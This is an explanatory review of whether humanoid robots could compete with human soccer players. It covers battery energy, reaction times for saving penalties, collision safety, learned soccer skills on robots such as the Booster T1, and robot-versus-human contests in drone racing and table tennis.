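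| 1.0 | Assumed for soccer, with sprints and electrical losses | 2 kWh | 10 kg |
| 1.6 | Asimo walking, mechanical work only | 3.2 kWh | 16 kg |

The robot's computers and electronics also need power. *Stay Seated* (2026) reports that a humanoid drew 111 watts just standing still. Supplying that power for two hours would add about a kilogram of battery.

A human player uses about one kilocalorie per kilogram of body mass for each kilometre of running, or 735 kilocalories for the match. About 100 grams of body fat holds that much energy. Burden and colleagues estimate that fat holds about 50 times as much useful energy as the same mass of battery.

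Even so, a 70-kilogram robot could reasonably carry ten kilograms of battery. The two-legged robot Cassie carried a similar share of its weight in batteries, 4 kilograms out of 31, and could walk for about four hours (*Feedback Control of a Cassie Bipedal Robot*, 2018). A team allowed to change batteries at half-time would need only half the mass. *Humanoid Robot Batteries* (Hawkins, 2026) cites the battery maker LG Energy Solution for a typical running time of two to four hours, and in November the Chinese company UBTech announced an industrial humanoid that runs for eight (TechNode, *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life*, 2026). However, these times are for walking and factory work. Sprinting requires power in many joints at once, and Hawkins points out that a battery built to store as much energy as possible may not hold its voltage under such bursts.

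A robot can already walk a long way on little energy if it does nothing else. Ranger, a walking machine, covered 65 kilometres on one charge, using about half as much energy per kilogram per kilometre as a walking person. The track was smooth, and a small rock could have tripped the robot.

### Reacting to a penalty

Signals travel far faster through a robot's wiring than through nerves. Burden and colleagues estimate that the delay is at least 1,000 times as long in a nerve as in a network cable, after allowing for body size. Human brains have vastly more neurons and connections than the artificial networks in robots, but nobody knows how many of them are needed for running. Some parasitic wasps fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400 neurons.

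Faster wiring could let a robot goalkeeper react to a penalty kick sooner than a person. A ball struck at 28 m/s covers the 11 metres to the goal in 0.39 seconds. A person takes about 0.2 seconds to start responding to what they see, and longer if they have to choose between responses. A robot could watch the ball for three frames of a 60-frame-per-second camera, which takes 0.05 seconds. Its controller might need another 0.02 seconds, the interval between commands in Huang and colleagues' robot. Other delays are small by comparison, since Xinhua gives the Booster T2's system latency as 0.004 seconds. The robot would start to move after about 0.07 seconds.

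Suppose the goalkeeper has to shift their body 2 metres to reach a shot heading just inside the post. From a standing start, the acceleration needed is 2 × 2 metres divided by the square of the time left. The person has 0.19 seconds left and needs about 11 times the acceleration of gravity (11 g). The robot has 0.32 seconds and needs about 4 g. Even with no delay, the robot would need 2.6 g, while a good sprinter leaving the blocks reaches about 1 g.

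So no goalkeeper, human or robot, is likely to save a well-placed penalty at that speed by waiting to see where it goes. Human keepers often dive before or just as the kicker strikes the ball, guessing or using clues from the run-up. A robot's quicker reactions would help a lot with slower or more central shots, but to save shots into the corners it would have to predict where the kicker will aim, as a human does.

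### Why good parts did not make a good runner

Burden and colleagues imagined a cyborg that combined the best parts of animals and robots. It burned fat, moved with muscle on a carbon-fibre frame, and had fast wiring and an enormous neural network. They suspected that roboticists still could not make it run as well as an animal, even in a simulation where nothing broke. If they are right, the difficulty lies in combining the parts.

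They gave four reasons why combining parts is hard. Engineers have no good measures of agility or robustness, so they cannot systematically improve either. Improving one part can make another worse, as happens with gears. Parts can behave together in ways that nobody could predict from testing them separately. There are also too many possible designs and controllers to try them all. They proposed developing small groups of parts together, such as a joint with its own motor, spring and force sensor, and then building robots from those groups.

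The cyborg argument rests on a suspicion that was untested at the time, but later evidence mostly supports it. Humanoids with batteries and electric motors have since beaten the human record for 100 metres, so those kinds of parts were good enough for that task. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) reports that the actuators in four-legged robots surpass muscle in power density and peak torque, although the robots still run much more slowly than animals.

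The fastest running robots are also specialised for speed, whereas a soccer robot also has to carry cameras. Unitree removed the head and other parts of its H1 humanoid to save weight before the robot reached 10 m/s, according to NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Hits 10 Metres/Second Sprint*.

Huang and colleagues' sprinting robot averaged 7.1 m/s over 100 metres, with its hip and knee joints working at about 99% of their torque limits. In simulation, it recovered from every push at 5.5 m/s, but at 6.5 m/s it recovered from only 56% of backward pushes and 72% of sideways ones, because its joints had almost no torque left over. When the researchers raised the torque limits in simulation, the robot ran faster, so when the joints are near their limits, stronger motors would help as well as better integration.

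The simulated robot also needed a lot of room to turn. At 6.5 m/s its turning circle had a radius of 24 metres, so turning back at that speed would have taken it across 48 metres of a pitch that is usually 68 metres wide. A soccer player would brake, plant a foot and turn within a few steps, but Huang and colleagues did not test this. Players make such turns constantly, often with an opponent leaning on them, so the ability to make them is a better measure than top speed of how well a body suits soccer.

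### Collisions with people

Haddadin and colleagues studied fouls from the 2006 World Cup and asked what would have happened if one of the players had been a robot. They thought a match against robots should be no more dangerous than an ordinary match, but that a robot that could never hurt anyone could presumably never win.

They recommended that robots weigh about as much as professional players, because the energy of a collision rises with mass. Weight is no longer a problem, since Unitree's H2 is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs 68 kilograms, according to Qazinform's *NVIDIA and Unitree reveal humanoid robot design*.

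A robot of the right weight can still be dangerous if its joints are too stiff. European car-safety tests allow a force of up to 2,500 newtons on the abdomen, less than a sixth of the 16,000 newtons in Rossi and colleagues' example of a wheeled robot hitting a person. Haddadin and colleagues simulated a robot leg striking the abdomen at 7.5 m/s. With a very stiff joint, the motor and leg hit as one mass, and the force clearly exceeded the limit. With a more flexible joint, the leg hit first with a force below the limit, and the force from the motor followed about 50 milliseconds later, which gave the robot time to detect the collision and brake. Springs in a robot's joints, which help it kick, therefore also make it safer to tackle.

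Elbows are another danger. One study found that 41% of head injuries in elite soccer come from an opponent's elbow, arm or hand. A force of about 660 newtons can break the upper jaw, and in simulation a bare elbow moving at 3 m/s easily exceeded that. Padding at least 4 centimetres thick kept the force below 660 newtons, provided the material was neither too soft nor too hard. The simulations covered only single limbs hitting simple models of a body, so a complete running humanoid would still need crash tests.

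Some risks depend on the robot's software, including its vision. A robot could kill a goalkeeper lying on the ground by mistaking the keeper's head for the ball and kicking it. Ball speed is another risk. Haddadin and colleagues found that a ball kicked by a person rarely causes serious head injury, but that one travelling 50% faster would be much more dangerous. A robot can now match a professional's shot, so it is worth capping ball speed before somebody builds one that kicks harder.

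The laws of soccer could probably accommodate such a match. They accept physical contact as a normal part of the game and forbid players to wear anything dangerous, a rule that a referee could apply to a robot's unpadded elbow. RoboCup's *Risk Evaluation of Robot Soccer with Humans in MSL* (2022), written for games between people and wheeled robots, accepts risks similar to those of ordinary soccer and puts safety ahead of fair play where the two conflict. A match against World Cup winners would need further rules on weight, padding, joint stiffness and ball speed. Organisers would have to settle these years ahead, because soft joints and padding also change how a robot runs and heads the ball.

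## Laboratory experiments in robot soccer

Running fast and kicking hard are of little use to a robot that can't find the ball or reach it with the correct foot ready to kick. Laboratory experiments test those abilities more cleanly than tournaments do, because researchers choose where the ball starts and count every attempt. Since 2022, the experiments have progressed from simulated players to real robots that relied on cameras around the room, and then to robots that use only their own cameras.

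### From simulated players to small robots

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took the first two steps. In *From motor control to team play in simulated humanoid football* (2022), Liu and colleagues first trained simulated humanoids to move by imitating motion-capture recordings of people playing soccer. Motion capture uses cameras around a room to track markers on a body or a ball. The simulated players then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played two-against-two matches. By the end they passed to each other and moved to where a teammate could pass to them, although nobody had programmed either behaviour. The simulator gave every player the exact positions of the ball and the other players.

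Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning agile soccer skills for a bipedal robot with deep reinforcement learning*, tested learned soccer skills on a real robot, the OP3, which is about half a metre tall. They trained one controller to get up after a fall and another to score. A third learned from both while playing one-on-one in simulation against earlier versions of itself. On the real robot, this third controller walked 181% faster than a scripted one, turned 302% faster, took 63% less time to get up and kicked the ball 34% faster. These figures compare two robot controllers, so they don't show how close the OP3 came to any human player.

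The OP3 could not see the ball. Its controller relied on a motion-capture system around the pitch to locate everything, so the robot could play only in that laboratory. In a DeepMind follow-up, the robot used its own camera and was trained on images rendered from a detailed computer model of the real surroundings. The team had to build such a model for each new place, and the robot reacted more slowly and succeeded less often in reality than in simulation.

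### Simulating a bad camera

In *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) aimed to remove the tracking system and the model of the surroundings. The team, from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and China Agricultural University, first released the work in November 2025. They used the Booster T1, a 1.2-metre, 30-kilogram humanoid with a camera in its movable head.

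Camera images vary greatly with light, grass and background, and simulating that variety takes a lot of computation, so the researchers kept images out of the training. On the real robot, a program called an object detector finds the ball, goalposts and line markings in the camera image and converts them into positions on the ground. The controller receives only a few numbers: where the ball seems to be, whether the camera can see it, where the goal is and which way the goal faces. A simulator can produce these numbers with little computation, but they must include realistic errors.

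To find out what those errors look like, the researchers recorded a robot for about an hour as it followed a ball that a person moved around the field. A motion-capture system recorded the true positions at the same time. From the difference they built what they call a virtual perception system, which reproduces four faults of the real camera:

- Position error: the reported position is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 0.124 times the distance to the ball plus 0.149 metres. That comes to 27 centimetres for a ball one metre away and 77 centimetres for a ball five metres away.
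- Delay: each position arrives about 116 milliseconds after the camera took the picture.
- Update rate: about 25 positions arrive each second, while the controller sends 50 commands a second to the joints.
- Missed detections: the detector finds a visible ball 90% of the time up to seven metres away and less often beyond that. It never finds a ball outside the camera's view.

The researchers later checked this model against about 7,000 camera frames from the real robot running the finished controller. The real errors also grew with distance but were slightly smaller than the simulated ones. Wang and colleagues think this is because the trained robot moved more steadily than the one they had recorded, so its camera shook less.

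### Learning to see and move together

Older soccer robots use one program to estimate where the ball is and another to decide how to walk. Neither program accounts for the other, so the walking program can turn the camera away from the ball. Wang and colleagues trained a single controller to do both.

The controller keeps the last second of observations, which is 50 sets of readings, and an encoder compresses them into 64 numbers. During training, a decoder uses those numbers to estimate things that the robot cannot measure directly, such as the ball's position and the robot's own speed. The simulator has the true values, so the training algorithm can use the decoder's errors to correct both the decoder and the encoder. The part of the controller that moves the joints also uses the 64 numbers, so they have to contain a good estimate of the ball's position in a form that is useful for moving.

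The movement part learns by reinforcement learning. A goal earns a reward, but goals are rare at first, so the robot also earns rewards for getting closer to the ball and moving it closer to the goal. Falling over carries a large penalty. Another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the robot's movements from recorded human ones, and the robot earns a further reward when its movements resemble the recordings. This method, called an adversarial motion prior, needed only 76 seconds of recorded walking and 30 seconds of kicks with the inside of the foot. Such kicks touch the ball over a wide area, so a small error in foot placement affects the aim less.

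The team ran 16,384 simulated robots in parallel for about a day. The simulator varied friction, weights and motor delays. It also shoved the robots and sometimes moved the ball as an opponent or referee might. The controller then ran on the real robot with no further training.

The robot learned some behaviours that were not in the recordings. When the ball rolled out of view, the robot turned its head and body in the direction the ball had gone. If it lost the ball near the edge of the field, it walked towards the centre and then turned on the spot to look around. When the goal was behind it, the robot pivoted on one foot and hooked the ball backwards with the other instead of walking round the ball.

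The researchers also trained a version of the controller without the decoder, then added one after training to estimate the ball's position from the controller's 64 numbers. Its estimates were no better than the raw camera readings. A second of memory was therefore not enough by itself, and the controller kept accurate information about the ball only when training with the decoder required it.

### What the Booster T1 could do

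In the last second before a kick, the controller's estimate of the ball's position was off by 18.6 centimetres, compared with 34.4 centimetres for the raw camera readings. The robot has to hit the ball with the inside of its foot, which is about 23 centimetres long, shorter than the raw error.

Wang and colleagues compared the speed of their learned controller with that of a hand-written strategy from the runner-up team in RoboCup's humanoid league. With the ball 1.5 metres away, the learned controller kicked after about 1.5 seconds whichever way the robot was facing. The hand-written strategy took about 2 seconds when the robot faced the goal and about 5 seconds when the goal was behind it, because the robot had to shuffle round the ball and line itself up. The learned controller kicked as the last step of its run-up. Each figure is an average of only five tests per direction, but the gap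 is too large to be luck.

To test accuracy, the researchers started the robot at the centre of a 14-by-9-metre field with goals 2.6 metres wide. They placed the ball at 14 positions and ran ten tests at each. The robot scored in about 80% to 90% of tests from positions near the goal and 60% to 70% from the harder ones farther back, and it never fell. These rates are less impressive than they sound, because Wang and colleagues describe no goalkeeper in these tests and the robot could kick again if its first attempt stayed in play.

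The robot's aim from far away probably also suffers because it is uncertain where the goal is. It estimates its position from its joint movements, and that estimate drifts by about 4 centimetres a second. Sightings of goalposts and line markings correct the drift, but only to within about a metre, a large error for a goal 2.6 metres wide.

Moving balls were much harder. In simulation, the robot scored more than half the time when the ball rolled at up to 0.5 metres per second, and less often at speeds between 0.5 and 1 metre per second. A firm pass between professionals travels at more than 5 metres per second. The real robot did somewhat better than the simulated one, because friction slowed the real ball as the robot chased it.

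The researchers also hid the ball from the simulated robot shortly before the kick. After 0.3 seconds or less without seeing the ball, the robot still kicked it more than 90% of the time and scored more than half the time. After longer gaps, it missed the ball in about 40% of trials. After a gap of about 0.6 seconds, the real robot abandoned the kick and began searching for the ball. This limit matters because opponents' legs often hide the ball in a real match.

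### The human goalkeeper

In August 2026 several German-language outlets, including Rhein-Zeitung (*Studie*, 2026) and Deutschlandfunk Nova (*Roboter trifft gegen Menschentorwart*), reported that a robot had scored against a human goalkeeper. The robot was the Booster T1, and the reports describe Wang and colleagues' study. The day before the Rhein-Zeitung story, the robot's maker, Booster Robotics (2026), announced that the study was the cover feature of a special issue of *Science Robotics*.

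The claim comes from a short passage about "interactive matches" with a human goalkeeper, in which the robot kept chasing the ball and shooting and sometimes got past the keeper. Wang and colleagues do not give the number of shots or goals, the distances, or who the goalkeeper was, so the keeper could have been a trained player or one of the researchers. Watson's *Dieser Fussball-Roboter kann einen menschlichen Torwart bezwingen* also notes the lack of a goal count or scoring rate.

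The 80% to 90% scoring rate comes from the separate tests described above, not from shots against the human goalkeeper. Deutschlandfunk Nova mentions both in the same sentence, which could suggest that the robot beat a person that often.

The controller also has no information about the goalkeeper. Its inputs describe the ball, the goal and the robot's own body, so it would take the same shot at an empty goal as at one with a keeper standing in the left half. The robot could not aim for the gap, so any goal it scored against a person happened because the keeper was slow or badly placed. Human strikers look at the keeper and often try to send them the wrong way. The test shows that the robot can keep playing while a person interferes, but not that it shoots at a human level against any stated group of goalkeepers.

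### Other ways to train a striker

Wang and colleagues trained their controller on noisy positions from the start. Xu, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input*, used the same robot but first trained a "teacher" controller that knew the true positions of the ball and the goal. The teacher learned to chase the ball, then to kick it towards the goal. A "student" controller then learned to copy the teacher while receiving positions with realistic errors, delays and gaps. Finally, the student practised by itself with the noisy positions.

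The last stage made the biggest difference, raising the student's scoring rate in simulation from 52.3% of trials to 79.5%, close to the teacher's 81.1% with perfect information. Copying alone fell short because the teacher always knew where the ball was, so it never showed the student what to do when unsure of the ball's position.

Xu and colleagues also had to stop the robot from moving too violently. Training usually includes a fixed penalty for jerky movement, but just before a kick the expected reward is so large that the penalty has little effect. They set a limit on rough movement instead. With the limit, the success rate was 79.5%, compared with 64.8% and 43.4% for the two fixed penalties they tried, and the robot used less than half as much energy as with the better of those penalties.

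The real Booster T1 made three attempts from each of five positions and scored on ten of the 15. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to almost 90%. The shots were also soft. The fastest ball in the simulated tests reached 4.13 metres per second, about a seventh of the speed of a professional's hard shot.

In *Learning Soccer Shooting Skills for Humanoid Robots*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided the training differently, into three stages. Their robot first learned to reproduce human kicking movements, then to use its view of the ball to kick from different positions, and finally trained for real-world physics. This order keeps the rewards for humanlike movement from conflicting with the rewards for hitting the ball while the robot is still learning the basic movement.

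All these systems work with positions of the ball and the goal. In *DAVIS*, Jin, Huo and colleagues (2026) instead fed the robot's depth image, in which each pixel records a distance, directly into the controller. Their robot was the E1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Noetix. During training, the controller also had to predict where the ball and the goal were. It received the true positions at first, and the researchers gradually replaced them with its own predictions. When they removed the predictions, it never scored in simulation. It also never scored a penalty when they locked the robot's head, because the ball kept leaving the camera's view.

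On real grass, the E1 took penalty kicks with no goalkeeper and one kick per attempt. It scored 26 of 38 from the easy positions, 28 of 49 from the medium ones and 33 of 60 from the hard ones, or 59% overall. The simulated robot had done much better, scoring 95% from the easy positions and 96% from the medium ones. Jin and colleagues blame the depth camera, whose images have gaps and errors that the simulator reproduces imperfectly. They also cut off the images at five metres, so a robot trained this way could not see most of a full-size pitch.

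### Dribbling and joining skills together

Dribbling takes longer than shooting, and the robot must keep the ball close over many touches. Jin and colleagues trained a second controller for dribbling. An operator chose the direction with a joystick, and the controller determined the steps and touches. The real robot reached a target with the ball in 22 of 28 trials, got past obstacles in 19 of 28 and completed a slalom in 17 of 28. This would not count as autonomous play under the 2050 goal, because a person chose the route.

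Maiorana, Spagnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Dribbling for Humanoid Soccer via Privileged Representation Learning*, left that choice to the controller, though only in simulation. Their Booster T1 had to take the ball to a target on the ground. It trained first with no obstacles, then with a stationary one, and finally with one that chased the ball. During these stages the controller was given the true positions. The researchers then froze it and trained another network to supply the same information from depth images.

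The robot succeeded in all 50 trials without an obstacle, in 96% with a stationary obstacle, and in 46% with a chasing obstacle. The chaser moved at only 0.1 to 0.4 metres per second, much slower than a person walks, yet the robot fell over in 52% of those trials. The simulator also helped the robot by supplying the ball's true position whenever the ball left the camera's view, which was almost a quarter of the time.

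Maiorana and colleagues conclude that the main problem was control, not vision, because perception errors were about the same for the stationary and the chasing obstacle. But the robot's estimate of the obstacle's position had an error of 1.26 metres in both cases. An error of that size may do far more harm when the obstacle is chasing the ball than when it stands still, so poor vision could still explain much of the failure.

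A match also requires a player to switch between skills. In *SkillX*, Ye, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained one controller for the E1 to trap the ball, dribble and shoot. Training one controller on several skills often fails because the skills need different movements and rewards, and improving one can spoil another. The team therefore gave each skill its own estimate of future reward and its own discriminator, which compared the robot's movements with human recordings of that skill.

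The hardest test was to trap the ball, dribble it through three points and then shoot. The simulated robot completed this sequence in 81.7% of 1,000 trials, compared with 45.6% for the best alternative method. To give the robot practice in switching between skills, the researchers began training with long spells of one skill and steadily shortened them. Without this, success on the hardest test fell to 30.4%, although success on a shorter sequence, a dribble followed by a shot, hardly changed.

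The real E1 succeeded in an average of 72.5% of attempts across four tasks. The team tested it with motion-capture tracking and with the robot's own head camera. In the simulated sequences, a fixed program switched the robot from one skill to the next, so the robot never had to decide whether to shoot or keep dribbling. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (November 2026) also describes a single controller for several soccer skills.

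### Saving shots

In *Humanoid Goalkeeper*, Ren, Long and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 to block flying balls with its hands. They divided the goal into six regions, such as low left and high right, and filmed a person making a save in each. During training, the robot earned rewards for reaching the ball and for moving like the person filmed making a save in the same region. It also learned to predict the ball's target region from the first moments of its flight.

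The real-world tests used a five-a-side goal, 3 metres wide and 2 metres high. The ball came from 3 to 5 metres away and took between 0.5 and 1 second to arrive, so it travelled at no more than 10 metres per second. For each region, the robot faced five shots with motion-capture tracking and five with only its own camera.

| Height of shot | Saves with motion capture | Saves with its own camera |
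|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Middle | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| High | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Total | 21 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The low shots account for the whole difference. The head camera has a narrow view, so the robot could see a low ball for less than 0.3 seconds before it dropped out of view, and fast electronics are no advantage after that. The ball was easier to track than a match ball would be, because it was highly reflective and stood out in infrared light.

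In simulation, the robot saved 81% of shots under normal conditions. This fell to 64% when the ball arrived in 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, and also to 64% when the shots spread over 4 metres instead of 3. A hard professional penalty takes about 0.4 seconds to reach the goal, which is 7.32 metres wide. Ren and colleagues also note that the robot tried to save every ball it saw, even those going wide, and could not plan where to stand before the next shot.

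### Learning to play as a team

Researchers have taught simulated robots far more teamwork than real ones. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer for Virtual Environments*, Taourirte and Mia (2025) trained simulated teams to play four against four. A basic version averaged 4.32 goals. Separating long-term strategy from moment-to-moment actions raised this to 5.26. In a third version, which completed 92.3% of its passes, each player responded to the average behaviour of the others. Averaging saves a lot of computation and makes larger teams easier to handle, but it seems a poor fit for soccer, where one unmarked striker can matter more than the other nine outfield players together.

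Four-legged robots played cooperative soccer outside simulation in a 2025 project that Xu and colleagues cite. Four legs make balance much easier, so the researchers could focus more on tactics. Two-legged robots have also played as teams in tournaments, some using Wang and colleagues' learned controller, but a hand-written program coordinated them. The program chose one robot as the attacker and switched on the learned controller only when that robot was close to the ball with enough clear space in front of it. The other robots used an ordinary walking controller to take up positions, block or pass.

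### What nobody has tested

The human goalkeeper was the only person who played against a humanoid in these experiments, and nobody counted the shots. No person marked, tackled or tried to dribble past a robot. The closest substitute for a human opponent was Maiorana and colleagues' slow chasing obstacle, which followed a fixed rule and never feinted. Robots received random shoves in training, but none of the studies measured how often a humanoid with an opponent leaning on it keeps the ball.

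The experiments also didn't test headers, throw-ins, volleys or controlling a long pass as it drops. Ren and colleagues' goalkeeper dealt with balls in flight but only knocked them away. Real humanoids passed to each other only in the tournaments, where hand-written rules determined when to pass.

The largest field in these experiments was also only 14 metres long, while a full-size pitch is usually 105 metres. If the Booster T1's position errors kept growing at the rate Wang and colleagues measured, the typical error for a ball 50 metres away would be more than six metres. The robot could run towards the ball and correct its estimate as it got closer, but it could not judge early whether it would reach the ball before an opponent.

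The trials were also short. Simulated practice in Wang and colleagues' study ended after at most 60 seconds, and Maiorana and colleagues' trials ended after 30. None of the studies measured whether a controller still kicks as accurately after an hour of play, when the motors are hot, the battery is low and the robot has fallen a few times.

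## Experiments against human opponents in other sports

Wang and colleagues' soccer robot scored some goals against a human goalkeeper, but the team did not report how many. In drone racing and table tennis, robots have beaten champions or professionals in scored contests with set rules, but those robots were not humanoid. Humanoids now play racket sports too, but mostly in unscored rallies or against weaker opponents.

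### Drone racing

Drone racing pilots fly small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates while wearing headsets that show live video from the drone's camera. A person and a program can fly identical aircraft, so neither has a hardware advantage.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) tested a program called Swift against three champions. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates, and the pilots had a week to practise. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It won 15 of the 25 races overall, and a program exactly as good as its opponents would win at least that many about one time in five. The races therefore put Swift at the champions' level but not clearly above it. Swift also flew the fastest race of the event, half a second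 quicker than the best human time.

Swift worked out its position from its camera, an inertial sensor (which measures acceleration and rotation) and a map of the gates. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation then set the thrust and the rate of turn. The researchers had also flown the real drone round the track under motion capture, measured how its perception and flight differed from the simulation, and added those differences to the simulator for more training. Wang and colleagues later modelled their soccer robot's camera errors in a similar way.

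Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. At 22 metres per second, about the top speed in those races, a drone travels 4 metres in the extra 180 milliseconds. Swift's inertial sensor also measured accelerations that a pilot sitting on the ground can't feel. But the pilots had cameras that refreshed four times as often, and they could carry on after a crash if the drone still flew, which Swift had never practised. Swift also depended on the track looking much as it had in training, so a change in the lighting could make it fail.

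An outside organiser set the conditions for a drone-racing contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The autonomous teams all flew the same drone, with one camera and an inertial sensor, and could not use motion capture at any stage. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, from Delft University of Technology, which beat three human world champions in a knockout. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) called this the first time an autonomous drone had beaten human champions in an international competition.

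The knockout tested who could finish as well as who was faster. None of the three pilots who faced MonoRace has a finishing time in those heats, and neither does MonoRace in the final. MonoRace was clearly fast, though. It won its semi-final in 16.59 seconds, while the losing finalist's best time in the tournament was 20.74 seconds. Flying that fast risked a crash. The version of the controller that won the time trial finished five of its seven flights, whereas the slowest and most reliable version finished 88% of its 43 flights.

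In January 2026 a human pilot, Minchan Kim of South Korea, beat an autonomous drone from the team TII Racing in a best-of-nine final (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). They had won four races each when the drone hit a gate in the ninth, according to Fast Company Middle East. TII Racing had also flown the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds according to Bernama. So more than three years after Swift's races in 2022, the best programs were still about level with the best pilots over a series, and crashes still decided races.

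### Table tennis with a robot arm

A racing drone can win while ignoring the other racer, but a table tennis player has to respond to whatever the opponent hits. The ball can travel faster than 20 metres per second and often passes between players in less than a quarter of a second, according to *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026).

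D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, tested a Google DeepMind system that controlled an industrial robot arm on rails. It won 13 of 29 matches against people it had not played before. It won every match against beginners and 55% of its matches against intermediate players, but none against the most advanced. The researchers called this amateur human level.

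The arm had 17 skills, such as returning an underspin serve with a forehand, and each skill was a small neural network. To train them, the researchers recorded a small amount of play between people and used those balls as starting points in simulation. They then let the robot play against people, added the new balls to the data and trained again. Repeating this kept the simulated balls close to the ones people hit. The researchers could not train a skill for very fast balls, because they had too little data and the arm was too limited.

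Sony AI, Sony's research division, built its own table tennis arm, called Ace. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), nine ordinary cameras and three event cameras, which record only changes in a scene, track the ball's position 200 times a second and its spin up to 700 times a second. Ace responds in 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. The arm has six rotating joints on top of two sliding ones. It can swing the racket at up to 22 metres per second, slightly faster than an elite player's smash, and can repeat a full swing every 0.8 seconds.

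Sony's table tennis robot Ace played its first official matches in April 2025, and Sony based its paper in *Nature* a year later on them. Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals. The elite players had more than ten years' experience and trained for an average of 20 hours a week (Walia, 2026, *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*). In December 2025 Ace beat the professional Mayuka Taira, according to Onmanorama's *Robot 'Ace' outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026).

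Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of Ace's next round of matches, against eight professionals. Each match was best of three games, and Ace played some opponents several times.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Date in 2026 | Matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (woman) | 195 | 17 February | All | No |
| Shiomi (woman) | 32 | 26 February | 75% | No |
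| Ono (man) | 296 | 4 March | None | No |
| Shiomi (woman) | 32 | 18 March | All | No |
| Okano (man) | 179 | 18 March | All | No |
| Kihara (woman) | 13 | 25 March | All | Yes |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 99 | 25 March | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi (man) | 211 | 25 March | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano (woman) | 5 | 21 April | All | Yes |

Ace therefore beat seven of the eight at least once. Mukai and colleagues say eight of nine, probably because they counted Shiomi twice. Ace lost matches to three of the four men but to only one of the four women. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist in the women's team event, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and about 50th among men, since a man with a stronger serve or more power might break through its defence. Ace had reached professional level but had not shown that it could beat the best men.

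None of the eight players had faced Ace before, so they had no chance to learn its weaknesses. Only Shiomi played it twice, and she did worse in March than in February. That is some evidence that Ace does not depend on surprise, but Sony kept improving the system, so it may have been better by March.

Ace improved over one year because Sony roughly doubled the size of the network that controls rallies, fitted stronger motors to two joints and trained the network on shots from matches against professionals. Ace now hits the ball about as fast as professionals do in rallies, but with less spin.

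Ace's serves come from a separate system. *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (Torrente, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) describes how a search program found serves in simulation and human experts then judged which ones were hard enough for matches. A small cup on the racket handle tosses the ball, since the arm has no second hand. Opponents failed to return 11% of the serves in April 2025, 1.6% in February 2026 and 21% in March 2026, so the rate depends a great deal on who is receiving. With better serves, Ace's estimated chance of winning a point on its own serve rose to between 51.5% and 58.7%, about the same as for top professionals.

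### Humanoids with rackets

A humanoid playing table tennis has to step towards the ball and keep its balance while swinging the racket. The humanoid in *HITTER* (2025) returned 24 of 26 balls thrown to it, and once kept up a rally of 106 shots with a person. It could also return smashes, with 0.42 seconds between the opponent's hit and its own. A person trying hard to win would probably have ended the 106-shot rally much sooner, so the rally was a test of consistency.

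In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to play table tennis for points. It first learned to hit a ball to a chosen spot on the table, then practised rallies against a copy of itself, and finally learned where to aim. On the real robot, the same controllers won three games against one recreational player, 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9.

In August 2026 the humanoid robot AgiBot A3 rallied with Ding Ning, an Olympic table tennis champion, at the opening ceremony of the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the company said the robot was not remotely controlled. The rally was an exhibition, so it does not show that the robot could have won points against her.

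*Learning Human-Like Badminton Skills for Humanoid Robots* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, February 2026) showed a real humanoid hitting a shuttlecock with single forehand and backhand lifts. By September, the humanoid in *Humanoid Badminton* (2026) was rallying with people, using forehands, backhands and jump returns. Jump returns are particularly hard for a robot because it has to time the hit and then land without falling.

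Tennis requires a player to cover much more ground. *Towards Professional Tennis Styles for Humanoid Robots with Adaptive Motion Planning* (2026) describes a system for Atom, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Dobot. The researchers recorded athletes' rallies and serves to develop the system, which used cameras to locate the ball and the robot.

### How fair the contests were

The table covers the robots that played people for points or raced them.

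| Robot | Human level reached | Robot's advantages | Left out or simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift drone (races in 2022) | Level with three champions | Reactions of 40 ms; inertial sensor | Avoiding the opponent; recovering from a crash |
| MonoRace drone (2025) | Beat three champions in a knockout | Inertial sensor; new motor commands 500 times a second | Avoiding other drones |
| TII Racing drone (2026) | Lost 5–4 to a champion | Inertial sensor | Varied surroundings, as on any fixed track |
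| DeepMind arm (2024) | Amateur | Cameras around the table; tracking of the opponent's paddle | Balance and footwork; a skill for very fast balls |
| Ace arm (2026) | Professional | Twelve cameras around the table; reactions of about 20 ms | Balance and footwork; two-handed serves; changing ends |
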